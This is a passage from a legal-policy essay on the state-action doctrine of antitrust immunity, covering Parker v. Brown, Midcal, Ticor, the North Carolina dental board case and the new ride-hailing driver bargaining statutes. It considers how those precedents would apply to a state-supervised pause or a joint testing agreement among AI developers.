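The Court still had to address the Commerce Clause, the ground on which Brown had won. Stone's first answer was similar to Yankwich's: the programme applied to raisins that growers sold to packers within California, before anyone shipped them elsewhere. But he called this test mechanical and also weighed California's interest against the nation's.

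Stone acknowledged that the programme raised the price of raisins in other states and reduced shipments to them. He upheld it anyway, mainly because low raisin prices were a serious local problem and the programme treated buyers in other states no worse than buyers in California, and because it fitted federal policy. Congress wanted to raise farm prices to "parity", the level at which farm products would buy as much as they had in an earlier base period. Parity for raisins in 1940 was about $80 a ton, but growers received less than $58 on average.

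The second reason limits the decision's reach. Stone expressly declined to say whether the programme would have survived a conflict with federal farm legislation if federal officials had not helped to draft and finance it. The decision therefore leaves open whether a state programme that raised prices without federal support, or despite federal opposition, would survive such a conflict.

### Who wrote the rule and who paid for it

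Growers petitioned for the programme, nominated the people who wrote it and voted on the result. Consumers in New York or Chicago paid more for raisins but had no vote in the growers' referendum or in California's elections. Frank Easterbrook estimated that more than 90% of the overcharge fell on people outside the state (quoted in Meese (2015), *Antitrust Federalism and State Restraints of Interstate Commerce*). A state law that slowed California's AI developers would raise the same problem, since most of their customers live elsewhere.

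The legal scholar Alexander Volokh points out that state enforcement can also make a cartel last longer, because the law can stop members from cheating and new producers from entering. The Prorate Act had some protections for buyers, including public hearings and the ban on unreasonable profits, but the officials who applied them answered to California's voters.

Supporters of the decision reply that Congress can protect consumers in other states whenever it chooses. If courts did so instead, they would have to decide which state laws harm outsiders too much. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar whose work Meese discusses, believes that federalism does not require the national government to let states impose the costs of their cartels on outsiders. But he thinks the Court read Congress's intentions correctly, and he doubts that judges could apply a rule against imposing such costs, because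 almost every state regulation has some effect on people elsewhere.

Einer Elhauge's *The Scope of Antitrust Process* raises a more basic objection. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, however important the state's interests are, so it would be odd if those interests could defeat the Sherman Act. This is a good criticism of balancing state policy against antitrust law, but Stone did not do that in the antitrust part of his opinion. He found no conflict between the two because he thought Congress had not tried to regulate the states.

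Congress's silence is harder to interpret. When the Sherman Act passed in 1890, courts thought Congress had no power over farming or manufacturing within a state. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Cantor*, quoted a promise in a House report from that year not "to invade the legislative authority of the several States". Courts later extended the Act to local production, and Stewart thought it would be wrong to use that extension to strike down state laws that Congress had meant to leave alone.

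Meese, by contrast, concludes from the same history that the Sherman Act's silence about state laws does not show that Congress approved of state-run cartels. He argues that the courts of 1890 would have struck down a state law that directly restrained trade with other states, so Congress had no reason to address such laws. He would invalidate state restraints that impose significant costs on other states, and notes that California could still have helped its raisin growers by taxing its own residents.

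Meese argues persuasively that Congress never considered the question. But that makes it hard to say Congress banned programmes like California's, so Stone's reading of the statute seems reasonable, even if the result was unfair to buyers in other states.

### What made the difference?

The growers' vote, the commission's approval and the state's power to enforce the programme might each explain the decision. The vote is the easiest to rule out, because Stone thought California could have imposed the programme on its own authority. He discussed the vote mainly because it made the programme look like a private agreement.

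The Supreme Court confirmed in *Cantor* that approval was not enough either. Detroit Edison, an electricity company, gave its customers light bulbs at no extra charge, and a druggist who sold bulbs accused it of using its electricity monopoly to restrain competition. State regulators had approved the practice as part of the company's rates, and the company could not stop without their permission. The Court still denied immunity, because the company had chosen the practice and Michigan had no policy of its own on light bulbs.

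*Schwegmann* (1951) suggests that a state cannot always protect a private price agreement by making outsiders obey it. Louisiana law forced shops to follow the minimum prices in contracts between a liquor supplier and other retailers, even if they had not signed one. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was not immune. Stewart attributed this result to a separate federal statute on resale prices, and Congress soon reversed the decision, so the case is not conclusive.

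The justices in *Cantor* disagreed about what had made California's programme different. Four of them, led by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought the 1943 decision protected only the state officials whom Brown had sued, which would make it little help to private companies. Stewart and two others thought it also protected anyone who obeyed a state's command, since otherwise it would mean only that Brown had sued the wrong people. Justice Harry Blackmun emphasised the state's close supervision and the instability of farm prices.

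Blackmun's mention of supervision suggests the most convincing explanation, that California's officials had the power to make the decision themselves. The commission could reject the growers' petition or rewrite the committee's programme, whereas Louisiana enforced whatever price the supplier had set. But Stone described the commission's powers without asking how it had used them, and his opinion mentions no change it made to the growers' proposal. Later cases closed this gap by requiring active supervision.

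## Wine prices, title insurance and dentists: when a state's approval counts

The Supreme Court announced its two conditions for immunity, clear articulation and active supervision, in a dispute over 27 cases of wine. California required every wine producer and wholesaler to file prices with the state. A producer could fix the price at which wholesalers sold its wine to shops. If it didn't, the wholesalers had to post one themselves, and one wholesaler's price bound all the others in the same part of the state. Anyone who charged less risked being fined or losing their licence.

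In July 1978 California charged Midcal Aluminum, a wholesaler in the south of the state, with selling wine below the prices set by the E. & J. Gallo Winery. Midcal admitted the charge and asked a court to end the state's wine-pricing system. It won, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980).

Like the raisin programme, the wine scheme bound unwilling sellers and carried penalties. A state commission had held hearings before adopting the raisin programme, but no official ever asked whether a wine price was reasonable. California had run a similar scheme for spirits, with five leading brands of gin all selling for $4.89 a bottle, until the state's supreme court struck it down.

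The justices drew two conditions from their earlier cases. The state must have "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed" the restraint as its policy, and it must actively supervise that policy. California met the first condition because its legislature plainly meant to let producers set prices, but it failed the second because the state only enforced the prices that private companies had chosen. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

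California could probably have kept its scheme, even with high prices, if officials had reviewed those prices. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a state would also be immune if it took over liquor distribution completely.

### How plainly must the legislature speak?

A legislature can allow companies to fix prices without ordering them to, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference, Inc. v. United States* (1985). Trucking companies in North Carolina, Georgia, Tennessee and Mississippi belonged to associations called rate bureaus, which proposed joint rates to each state's public service commission, though any company could propose its own rate instead. The federal government sued the bureaus, and the lower courts held that immunity covers only conduct a state compels.

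The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It thought a state might have good reasons to let companies choose whether to propose rates jointly. Joint proposals save the companies money and give the commission fewer filings to study, while a company that finds the joint rate too high can file a lower one and win customers. If only compulsory price fixing were immune, states would have a reason to compel it, which would restrain trade even more. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that these states merely tolerated price fixing, so banning it would not have disrupted their regulation.

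The decision also settled the argument in *Cantor* in favour of Justice Stewart's view that immunity protects private companies as well as state officials.

Three of the four states had statutes that expressly allowed joint rates. Mississippi's only required its commission to set "just and reasonable" rates. The Court held that this was enough, because Mississippi had clearly replaced price competition with regulation, and legislatures create agencies to work out details they cannot foresee. But the policy of replacing competition had to come from the state itself, normally from the legislature, so the commission could not have adopted it on its own authority.

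In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013), a state legislature had said too little to confer immunity. In 1941 Georgia let its counties and cities create public hospital authorities and gave them 27 powers, including the power to acquire hospitals (law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc.*, 2013). The authority in Albany owned one of the two hospitals in Dougherty County, and in 2010 that hospital proposed buying the other. The FTC objected, and the hospital side claimed immunity, arguing that Georgia had authorised such purchases.

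The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence. It could succeed only if Georgia had foreseen the harm to competition, and granting a power to buy hospitals did not show that Georgia had. The Court compared that power to the "general corporate powers" that states routinely give private companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Issues Landmark Ruling in Hospital Merger Case*. Clear articulation requires the loss of competition to be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power that the legislature granted.

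This explains why Mississippi's vague statute was enough and Georgia's was not. A commission that sets trucking rates necessarily displaces price competition, but a hospital authority can buy and run hospitals for decades without creating a monopoly.

By the same reasoning, a state law allowing AI developers to "cooperate on safety" would probably not protect a coordinated pause, because developers can cooperate on testing without delaying anything. A law that expressly allowed agreements to delay training or release would be much more likely to protect one. A law that required a state agency to decide when developers may release a model might also protect a pause, even if it did not mention agreements.

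### Officials without the power to say no

Clear articulation shows that the legislature wanted some restraint of competition, but not that it wanted the particular one the companies chose. Active supervision is meant to ensure that the state approves that particular restraint.

*Patrick v. Burget* (1988) concerned peer review, in which doctors judge whether a colleague is fit to keep treating patients at a hospital. Oregon required hospitals to have peer review. A surgeon who had started a practice that competed with a local clinic claimed that the clinic's doctors were using it to drive him out.

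The Supreme Court held that state officials must "have and exercise power" to review particular anticompetitive acts and to disapprove those that conflict with state policy. No Oregon official had the authority to overturn a decision against a doctor, so the clinic's doctors were not immune.

The doctors also warned that nobody would take part in peer review if it could lead to antitrust suits, and that patients would suffer. The Court answered much as it had in the engineers' case, saying that this was an argument for Congress. Congress had already passed a law in 1986 that shields much good-faith peer review from damages, but it came too late for these defendants. The law is an encouraging precedent for AI developers who want a narrow exemption for safety work, although judging one doctor restrains competition far less than an industry-wide pause would.

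### Title insurance and approval by silence

Oregon's officials lacked the power to intervene. The state officials in *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), a U.S. Supreme Court case, had that power but hardly used it.

Title insurance protects people who buy property or lend against it if, for example, a deed turns out to be forged. Before issuing a policy, the insurer searches the public records for problems. Several of the largest American title insurers agreed on their fees for this work through rating bureaus, which filed the joint fees with state insurance offices. Under what lawyers call a negative option, the fees took effect unless the state rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days.

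The FTC accused the companies of price fixing in 1985. An administrative law judge, who hears such cases at the agency, then examined what the regulators in four states had actually done:

| State | What regulators could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Audit the bureau and hold hearings on its rates | Neither. One official said he had reviewed a 20% increase in 1981 carefully, but that he had no authority to question some expenses he found high |
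| Wisconsin | Examine the bureau regularly and reject rates after hearings | Neither. They approved new rates in 1971 and received the justification in 1978. In 1981 they checked the figures behind an 11% increase, but not the insurers' expenses |
| Arizona | Examine the bureau at least every five years | Nothing. They announced a comprehensive investigation in 1980 but never conducted it |
| Montana | Reject the bureau's only major filing, in 1983 | They let it take effect at once and asked for more profit data, which the bureau apparently never sent |

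The Court denied immunity in Wisconsin and Montana by six votes to three, and told the appeals court to reconsider the other two states. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the "mere potential" for supervision cannot replace an actual decision by the state. He added that courts should ask whether officials used enough independent judgment to make the price the state's own choice, not how well the state regulates.

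By then the rating bureaus no longer existed. The insurers had abandoned them between 1981 and 1985, after private plaintiffs filed many suits for treble damages. So private litigation had stopped the joint fees before the FTC filed its complaint, and several years before anyone knew whether the companies were immune.

A regulator's silence does not always destroy immunity. The trucking rates also took effect if the commissions did nothing, but the trial court had found that the commissions held regular hearings on them, and the federal government had conceded that the states supervised the bureaus. In *Ticor* the Court also did not rule out lighter methods of supervision. Regulators might review a sample of filings or specify a permitted rate of return, and an infrequent lapse might not end immunity.

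The mention of a specified rate of return could help AI developers. If a model fails a dangerous-capability test and its developer has to stop work immediately, officials have no time to hold a hearing. A state could instead approve the test, the threshold and the length of the pause beforehand, and argue that it had already made the decision. That argument would be much weaker if the companies could change the test or use their own judgment about who had failed it.

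### The dentists who regulated their rivals

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the supervision requirement to some state agencies. The board licensed North Carolina's dentists. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and other dentists elected them. Hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. The dental statute gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

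Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, people who were not dentists were offering the service more cheaply, often from mall kiosks. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant period earned substantial fees from whitening.

The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, without involving its hygienist or consumer member. From 2006 it sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling teeth-whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also suggested that malls consider evicting the whitening kiosks, and the cheaper providers left the market.

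North Carolina's dental statute did not mention teeth whitening. If the board had adopted a formal rule on the subject, an independent state commission would have reviewed it. The board could also have asked a court to stop the whitening providers. Because it sent letters instead, state officials may not have known about the campaign.

Like the engineers before it, the board made a safety argument. The FTC rejected that argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists is safe.

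In the Supreme Court, the board relied on its status as a state agency and did not claim that anyone supervised it. It lost six to three. Kennedy held that an agency needs active supervision if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the market it regulates. He reasoned that people in the dentists' position can easily confuse their own interests with the public's, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

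A dental board is more like a trade association than a city. Cities need only clear articulation. The Court decided this in *Hallie v. Eau Claire* (1985), because voters elect a city's leaders and a city regulates too many things to have a private stake in each.

### What the records must show

Kennedy wrote that supervision can be flexible and does not require officials to take part in an agency's daily work, but he listed four requirements that always apply. The company or board claiming immunity must prove that it qualifies, so gaps in the records count against it. The table lists records that would probably help or hurt a claim, based mostly on the facts of these cases.

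| Requirement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor reviews the substance of the decision, not only the procedure | A staff analysis of the restraint's costs and benefits, measured against the goals of the statute | A note confirming that the forms are complete and the sums add up |
| The supervisor can veto or change the decision | A statute granting the power, and past decisions in which officials used it | Testimony that officials could only advise, or had no authority to question key figures |
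| The supervisor actually decides | A dated decision with reasons, issued before the restraint began | A deadline that passed in silence, or a request for data that nobody answered |
| The supervisor is not active in the market | Employment histories and disclosures of financial interests | A current licence or job in the regulated industry |

The second requirement is the easiest to check, because the statute either grants the power or doesn't. The first is harder, because an official can sign a long analysis that the companies wrote. A plaintiff would want to compare the companies' submission with the state's final decision and see what officials asked in between. A supervisor that has refused or amended some proposals will look more convincing than one that approved them all, but the cases do not require a refusal.

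Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the new test created more uncertainty than it removed. He asked whether a controlling number is always a majority, and whether the result would change if the board's members were orthodontists who did not whiten teeth. He also asked how the test would apply to a dentist who stops practising during a short term on the board and then goes back.

FTC staff answered several of these questions in guidance published in October 2015. In their view, a board member is an active market participant if the board licenses them or regulates services they provide. This includes members with a different speciality and those who suspend their practice while they serve. A minority can also control a board, for example if it has a veto. If the same approach applied to AI regulators, a state could not avoid the problem by having engineers on leave from frontier developers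 run the supervising office.

Under the guidance, a good supervisor first collects the necessary information, perhaps through public hearings, written comments or a study of market conditions. The supervisor then judges the proposal on its merits, using the standards the legislature set, and approves, changes or rejects it in a written decision that gives reasons. All this should happen before the restraint takes effect.

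The staff said, for example, that an attorney general who regularly advises a board does not supervise it, and neither does an official who sits on the board with one vote among many. The guidance does not bind the courts or the FTC's commissioners, but a company that followed it would have most of the evidence it would need in court.

States do not have to supervise their boards. According to the guidance, a legislature can instead leave a board subject to antitrust law, make its role advisory, or appoint members with no financial interest in the profession.

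### Is the test fair?

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor put the companies' case well in her *Ticor* dissent. She argued that a company cannot control its regulator and may not know how closely officials read its filing. Two companies could therefore do the same thing in two states with identical laws, and only one would owe treble damages, because its regulator was lazy. She also feared that a reasonable proposal would be riskier than an outrageous one, since officials would have less reason to change it.

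Her first objection is serious, but less so on the facts of that case. The insurers' own bureaus had failed to send Montana and Wisconsin the information officials requested, so the insurers had good reason to know that nobody had examined their fees properly. Companies can also protect themselves by waiting for a written decision before they act. The second objection seems weaker, because officials can study a proposal thoroughly and then approve it unchanged.

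Justice Antonin Scalia voted with the majority but agreed with the dissenters that the ruling would lead to more litigation and that some state programmes would collapse because nobody would risk joining them. A doctor in a peer review system might not learn whether the state's supervision was active enough until after a trial. Scalia accepted these consequences partly because he doubted that states should be able to immunise private collusion at all.

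Alito thought a state agency should be immune simply because it is a state agency. He pointed out that states had put practising doctors and dentists on licensing boards since before the Sherman Act, because these people understand the work. He also argued that California's raisin programme would have failed the majority's test because of the growers' role in it.

That is not certain, because a separate state commission had to approve the programme. But today the growers would need records showing that the commission had really examined their proposal. Alito made a stronger point when he asked why courts should look only for board members who work in the industry. Companies can capture a regulator in other ways, and a supervisor with no ties to the industry may still depend on it for information. This would be a particular problem in AI, where developers know far more about their unreleased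 models than any official does.

States have taken both sides. In 1992 Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states urged the Court to reject a broad immunity, even though two of them had approved the fees in question. They wanted to regulate an industry without accidentally legalising its cartels. But the National Law Journal reported before the North Carolina ruling that 23 states supported the board, along with the American Medical Association and the American Dental Association. One antitrust lawyer told the paper that active supervision could affect who sits on boards and how much states spend on overseeing them.

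Kennedy defended the test by arguing that voters need to know whom to blame. If a legislature permits price fixing in vague terms and officials then ignore it, consumers pay more and no politician has visibly chosen that result. A signed decision shows voters who is responsible. The argument is convincing for services that people buy locally, such as dentistry, but less so for AI because, as with the raisin programme, customers in other states can't vote in the state that gave the approval.

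Supervision also costs money, and officials who have to defend their work in court have less time to do it. These burdens seem acceptable for a restraint as serious as an agreement on price or output. They would be harder to justify for shared incident reports or joint testing, which developers can probably defend without immunity.

### Rulings since 2015

Appeals courts have since applied the test to several other schemes. In *Veritext v. Bonin* (2018), the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas revived an antitrust claim against Louisiana's board of court reporters. The board had cracked down on discounts for frequent customers but had not shown that the state supervised the crackdown.

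The clear articulation requirement also still defeats some claims of immunity. In *Diverse Power v. City of LaGrange* (2019), a Georgia city charged some customers outside its borders more for water unless they installed natural gas appliances, which would use gas the city sold. State law allowed cities to supply water and gas, but the appeals court did not think the legislature had foreseen that a city would use its water service to sell gas. The city was therefore not immune, even though it did not need state supervision.

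Public bodies sometimes win. In *Edinboro College Park Apartments v. Edinboro University Foundation* (2017), private landlords sued over a Pennsylvania state university's rule that made more students live in campus housing. The appeals court treated the university much like a city, so the university did not need active supervision to be immune. The court held that the foundation that had built the housing was immune too.

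A dispute over teeth aligners confirmed Scalia's fear that defendants might have to wait for a trial. SmileDirectClub sold aligners by mail and used technicians to scan customers' teeth. Georgia's dental board adopted a rule requiring a dentist to be in the building during a scan, and the governor approved it. In 2020, three appeals judges ruled that the board's members had not yet shown that the state actively supervised them, despite the governor's approval. In 2021, the full court dismissed the appeal without deciding that question. It held that defendants who are denied state-action immunity normally cannot appeal until the case is over. The appeals court that covers California had taken the same position in 2017, in SolarCity's case against an Arizona power utility.

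So even if immunity protected an AI developer from a judgment, the developer might still have to go through a trial, unless the statute and the state's written decision were clear enough for a court to dismiss the complaint early.

Who does the supervising can also decide a case. In 2018, the same appeals court held that the city of Seattle could not provide the required state supervision of private price setting by ride-hailing drivers.

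## Ride-hailing drivers: sector-wide bargaining under state supervision

Uber and Lyft classify their drivers as independent contractors, which makes each driver a small business under antitrust law. If drivers agree on the lowest pay they will accept, a court may treat the agreement as price fixing, as the Supreme Court did when self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C. held out for higher fees.

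Congress exempted ordinary union activity by employees from antitrust law in statutes of 1914 and 1932. Courts have usually denied the exemption to independent contractors, but in 2022 the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts and Puerto Rico applied it to jockeys who had stopped racing to get higher pay. The court reasoned that the jockeys were selling their labour, whatever their formal status. Drivers might benefit from the same argument, although they supply a car as well as their labour, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision.

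The companies need antitrust protection too. In sector-wide bargaining, one union negotiates common terms with a whole industry, so Uber and Lyft would have to agree with each other on what they pay drivers. Without an exemption, they would risk liability as a cartel of buyers. State-action immunity appeals to legislators because it can protect both the drivers and the companies.

### Seattle's ordinance

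In 2015 Seattle adopted the first American law of this kind, according to OnLabor's *Ninth Circuit Puts the Brakes on Uber Unionization*. The ordinance required each ride-hailing company to bargain over pay and other subjects with a union that a majority of its qualifying drivers had chosen. An arbitrator would settle a deadlock, and a city official would review the result.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members included Uber and Lyft, challenged the ordinance. A judge dismissed its first suit in 2016 because no union had yet asked to represent the drivers. The Chamber sued again in 2017, after the Teamsters union started organising the drivers. The federal appeals court that covers Washington state blocked the ordinance in September 2017 and unanimously denied the city immunity in May 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle*.

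Seattle failed both conditions for immunity. Its failure on clear articulation is more surprising, because Washington's legislature had expressly allowed cities to regulate taxis and other hired cars "without liability under federal antitrust laws". But the court read those statutes as covering the rides that passengers buy, whereas the ordinance dealt with what drivers pay a company for referring passengers to them through its app. The legislature had not addressed price fixing in the market for referrals, so its general statement about antitrust liability did not cover the ordinance.

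Seattle argued that the agreements would be actively supervised because a city official would review each one. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Hallie*, a city does not normally need state supervision when it does the regulating itself, but a footnote to the decision requires state supervision when private parties do the regulating. Here a union and a company would set the pay, and Washington state had no part in reviewing their agreements, so the city official's review could not meet the requirement.

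In a brief archived by the national association of state attorneys general (NAAG, 2020), fourteen states urged the court to rehear the case, arguing that its decision required too much detail in state statutes and too much state involvement in what cities do. The first objection has some merit, since the Supreme Court had accepted a much vaguer Mississippi statute on trucking rates. The second is weaker because a state that wants a city official to supervise private price setting could presumably appoint that official as its own agent, which Washington had not done.

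Losing immunity did not by itself make the ordinance illegal, so the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the bargaining would violate the Sherman Act. Seattle then removed pay from the subjects of bargaining, and in 2020 it passed a separate ordinance that set minimum pay for drivers directly. A government that sets pay itself does not need to immunise an agreement, but it has to work out the right rate without a negotiation.

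### The statutes in Massachusetts and California

OnLabor noted that the Seattle ruling had shown state governments how to pass such a law. Massachusetts voters approved one, Question 3, in November 2024, with 53.9% in favour after officials had counted 95% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Win Right to Unionize* (2024). California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1340 in October 2025. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026).

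Both texts open with language intended for judges. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act giving transportation network drivers the option to form a union* (2024), put forward by the organisers of Question 3, makes it public policy "to displace competition with regulation of the terms and conditions of work". It also commits the state to actively supervising the bargaining and explicitly claims state-action immunity. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) acknowledges that the agreements would restrain competition, but finds that the benefit to the state's economy "outweighs the anticompetitive effect of those agreements". It also declares that state-action immunity should apply.

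A state cannot create immunity just by announcing it, as Chief Justice Stone wrote in the raisin case, so the procedures matter more:

| | Massachusetts | California |
|---|---|---|
| Support a union needs to get drivers' contact details | 5% of active drivers | 10% of active drivers |
| Support it needs to represent everyone | 25%, or a majority in an election | 30%, or a majority in an election |
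| Companies' consent to a deal | Companies with 80% of rides, and at least two of them, unless they negotiate through an association | Companies with 80% of rides, including the two largest |
| Drivers' consent | Majority vote of those with 100 trips in the previous quarter | Under the union's own rules |
| Deadlock over pay | An arbitrator can set it | An arbitrator can only recommend it |
| Final decision | Secretary of Labor | Public Employment Relations Board |
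| Longest term | Three years | Five years |

"Active" drivers are roughly the busier half. California's board takes all drivers who gave at least 20 rides in six months and counts as active those at or above the group's median number of rides, so 30% of active drivers is about 15% of that group. Massachusetts starts from drivers with at least five rides, and 25% of its active drivers is about one in eight of that group. In both states, a rival union or a large enough group of opponents can force an election, but in California they can't once a majority of active drivers has signed up.

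Business and community groups objected that a small minority could decide for everyone, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025). The drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United also opposed the bill, because it thought workers would lose the right to decide whether and how to unionise. These are fair criticisms of the bills as labour law, but they matter less for antitrust immunity, which did not depend on the growers' vote in the raisin case either.

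The two laws differ most on pay. In Massachusetts, the arbitrator can award whatever pay seems just and reasonable, subject to the Secretary's approval. California's arbitrator can impose terms on subjects such as paid leave and appeals by drivers whose accounts a company has shut off, but cannot set earnings above the existing legal minimum. This is because Proposition 22, which California voters passed in 2020, limits what the state can impose on the companies. A higher rate therefore needs the consent of both Uber and Lyft, assuming they remain the two largest companies.

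### The state's review

The Massachusetts Secretary of Labor gives the union, the companies and the drivers up to 30 days to comment on the deal. The Secretary then has 60 days to approve or reject it, and can recommend changes that would make it acceptable. The criteria include whether drivers would earn enough to live without public benefits, what the companies can afford, and how the deal would affect the service. If market conditions change later, the Secretary can modify the terms after another round of comments.

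In California, the board's general counsel examines the agreement first and may demand more evidence from both sides. Two of the five questions in the review are whether the agreement would have anticompetitive effects "beyond those contemplated by this act" and whether it came from fair, arm's-length bargaining or arbitration. The general counsel normally has 60 days to recommend approval or rejection and must give written reasons either way. The board then has 21 days to issue a final order. It can reject the agreement but not rewrite it, and any later amendment also needs its approval.

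A deal cannot take effect in either state just because an official stays silent, which avoids the problem that led the title insurers to lose their immunity. The reviewers also hold public office and do not drive for Uber or manage it, so they should not have the conflict of interest that defeated the North Carolina dental board's claim to immunity. California requires written reasons, which closely follows the FTC staff's advice on supervision. The Massachusetts text does not expressly require the Secretary to explain an approval, though a careful Secretary would write an explanation anyway.

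In both systems, state approval also extends the deal to companies that opposed it. In Massachusetts, the Secretary's decision binds every ride-hailing company except businesses that offer a few rides as a sideline. California's agreement binds the largest companies that together account for 95% of rides. A smaller company can opt in. If it later grows into that group, it must follow the agreement immediately and for the rest of the term, even if it shrinks again. All drivers who use a covered company's app get the agreed terms, whether or not they joined the union.

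Extending the deal would not by itself protect the original signatories from antitrust liability. But here the official must review the deal before extending it, and that decision can also provide the state supervision they need.

California's law also requires the board to call emergency negotiations within three business days if a company persuades a court to exempt it from some of an agreement's terms. If the negotiations fail, the union or any other covered company can cancel the whole agreement. This provision makes sense because, as in the five-company example, each company outside an agreement makes it less attractive to those still bound by it.

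### Progress by late 2026

Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026. Solis (2026) reports in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* that the union represents more than 70,000 drivers and that its 100-member committee has been negotiating with Uber and Lyft since August. By 17 November the two sides had tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration, but they disagreed about how a company may deactivate a driver's account and had not begun to discuss pay. Adame (2026) reports in *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages* that union leaders accused the companies of lacking urgency. Lyft told Solis that it was bargaining in good faith.

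Under the initiative, either side can ask the state for a mediator if they have not agreed within 180 days of certification. That period ended in November. If mediation fails, one side can request arbitration, but the drivers must first vote on whether to send the dispute to an arbitrator or dismiss their union. The risk of dismissal gives the union a reason to settle.

California is further behind. A union could not apply for certification until May 2026, and the state's drivers were still organising in June, according to *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026). Bargaining there could cover many more drivers, since the Governor of California (2025) put the number in the state at more than 800,000.

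Before the Massachusetts vote, the Tufts Center for State Policy Analysis' *Question 3* predicted serious legal challenges. Challengers could argue that federal labour law displaces these statutes. As the California committee's analysis explains, states cannot regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act even arguably covers. The Act excludes independent contractors, and the appeals court in the Seattle case rejected the Chamber's argument that this exclusion prevents local governments from giving contractors bargaining rights. Both new statutes cover only drivers who are not employees under federal law. If a federal decision reclassified them as employees, most of the system would probably collapse.

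An antitrust plaintiff would have more to challenge once an official approves a pay rate, because until then there is no state review for a court to judge. A plaintiff could still challenge the negotiations themselves, in which rival companies may spend months discussing what they pay and what they can afford. The companies would have a good defense, because the Supreme Court protected truckers who jointly proposed rates to a state commission. Massachusetts strengthens that defense by treating a deal as "negotiated recommendations" to the Secretary, so the state's decision sets the terms, not a private contract. Judges will still want to know whether the Secretary made a real decision.

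### How well the model would transfer

The most useful lesson from Seattle for other industries is that the statute should describe exactly the restraint it authorizes. Washington's taxi statutes mentioned antitrust liability but did not protect the city from it, so adding a similar clause to a general law on AI safety might not protect a coordinated pause.

California's limit on what the agreement can cover is also worth copying. Each company keeps "exclusive control" over its own pricing, software and areas of service, and the board may not approve a deal that interferes with this. Uber and Lyft can therefore negotiate drivers' pay together, but they get no protection if they use the meetings to agree on fares. A similar clause could leave AI developers fully subject to antitrust law if they discussed subscription prices or divided up customers. Permitted agreements could still affect prices.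 Higher pay for drivers will probably raise fares at both companies, and a delayed AI model may let its rivals charge more.

The rule that lets the largest companies bind smaller ones is riskier. Uber and Lyft could agree to pay rates that a new competitor cannot afford, much as the coal companies in *Pennington* allegedly used the minimum wage against smaller mines. California's arbitrator must consider the effect on small companies and new entrants, and the general counsel might catch the same problem in a negotiated deal when reviewing it for anticompetitive effects. Massachusetts lets every company comment before the Secretary decides. In AI, the leading developers could agree on a testing programme that costs them little but would ruin a start-up, so a reviewer would need to check the effect on smaller developers before extending it.

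Bargaining over pay also has a safeguard that a safety agreement would lack. Drivers want higher pay and companies want to pay less, so each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's arguments, and the state can learn a lot from their disagreement. Frontier developers negotiating a pause would all be on the same side of the market, and all of them might profit from slower competition. To provide the same safeguard, a statute would have to include parties with opposing interests, such as business customers or developers outside the agreement, and give them access to the evidence.

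Officials would also find a safety rule harder to judge than a pay rate. A labour department can compare a proposed rate with rents, fuel costs and wages in similar jobs. To judge a test for dangerous capabilities, officials would need technical staff and access to unreleased models. They would have more to do after approving the rule, too, because deciding whether a particular model failed the test takes more judgment than checking whether a driver received the agreed rate.

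The timetables would also need to change. Normal review takes up to 81 days in California and 90 in Massachusetts, about as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei reportedly wants developers to wait before using a new model to improve AI. A three-year term can be reasonable for pay rates, but a capability test may be obsolete within months. The Massachusetts Secretary's power to modify terms partway through an agreement would therefore suit AI better than California's system, where the board has no express power to reopen one on its own initiative.

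California's agreement sets a minimum, so any company can compete for drivers by paying more. An agreement on AI testing could work the same way, with each developer free to test more thoroughly than its rivals. A pause would restrict competition more than a pay floor does, because it has to stop a developer from releasing a model sooner than the others would like. A state that used these statutes as a template would therefore have to supervise a pause more closely.

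## Industry codes of 1933 and state-approved hospital mergers: the effect on prices

American courts grant state-action immunity when officials have really made the decision to restrain competition, without asking whether that decision was good for customers. Economists have measured what happened to prices under the federal industry codes of 1933 to 1935 and after a series of hospital mergers that states have approved since the 1990s, and their findings offer some evidence on that question.

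### How the codes worked

In 1933 American output per adult was 39% below its long-run trend. President Franklin Roosevelt blamed the depth of the Depression on excessive competition, which he thought reduced demand by pushing down prices and wages (Cole and Ohanian, 2004, *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*). His adviser Hugh Johnson pointed to the First World War, when the government had ignored the antitrust laws and wages and output had risen. In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act.

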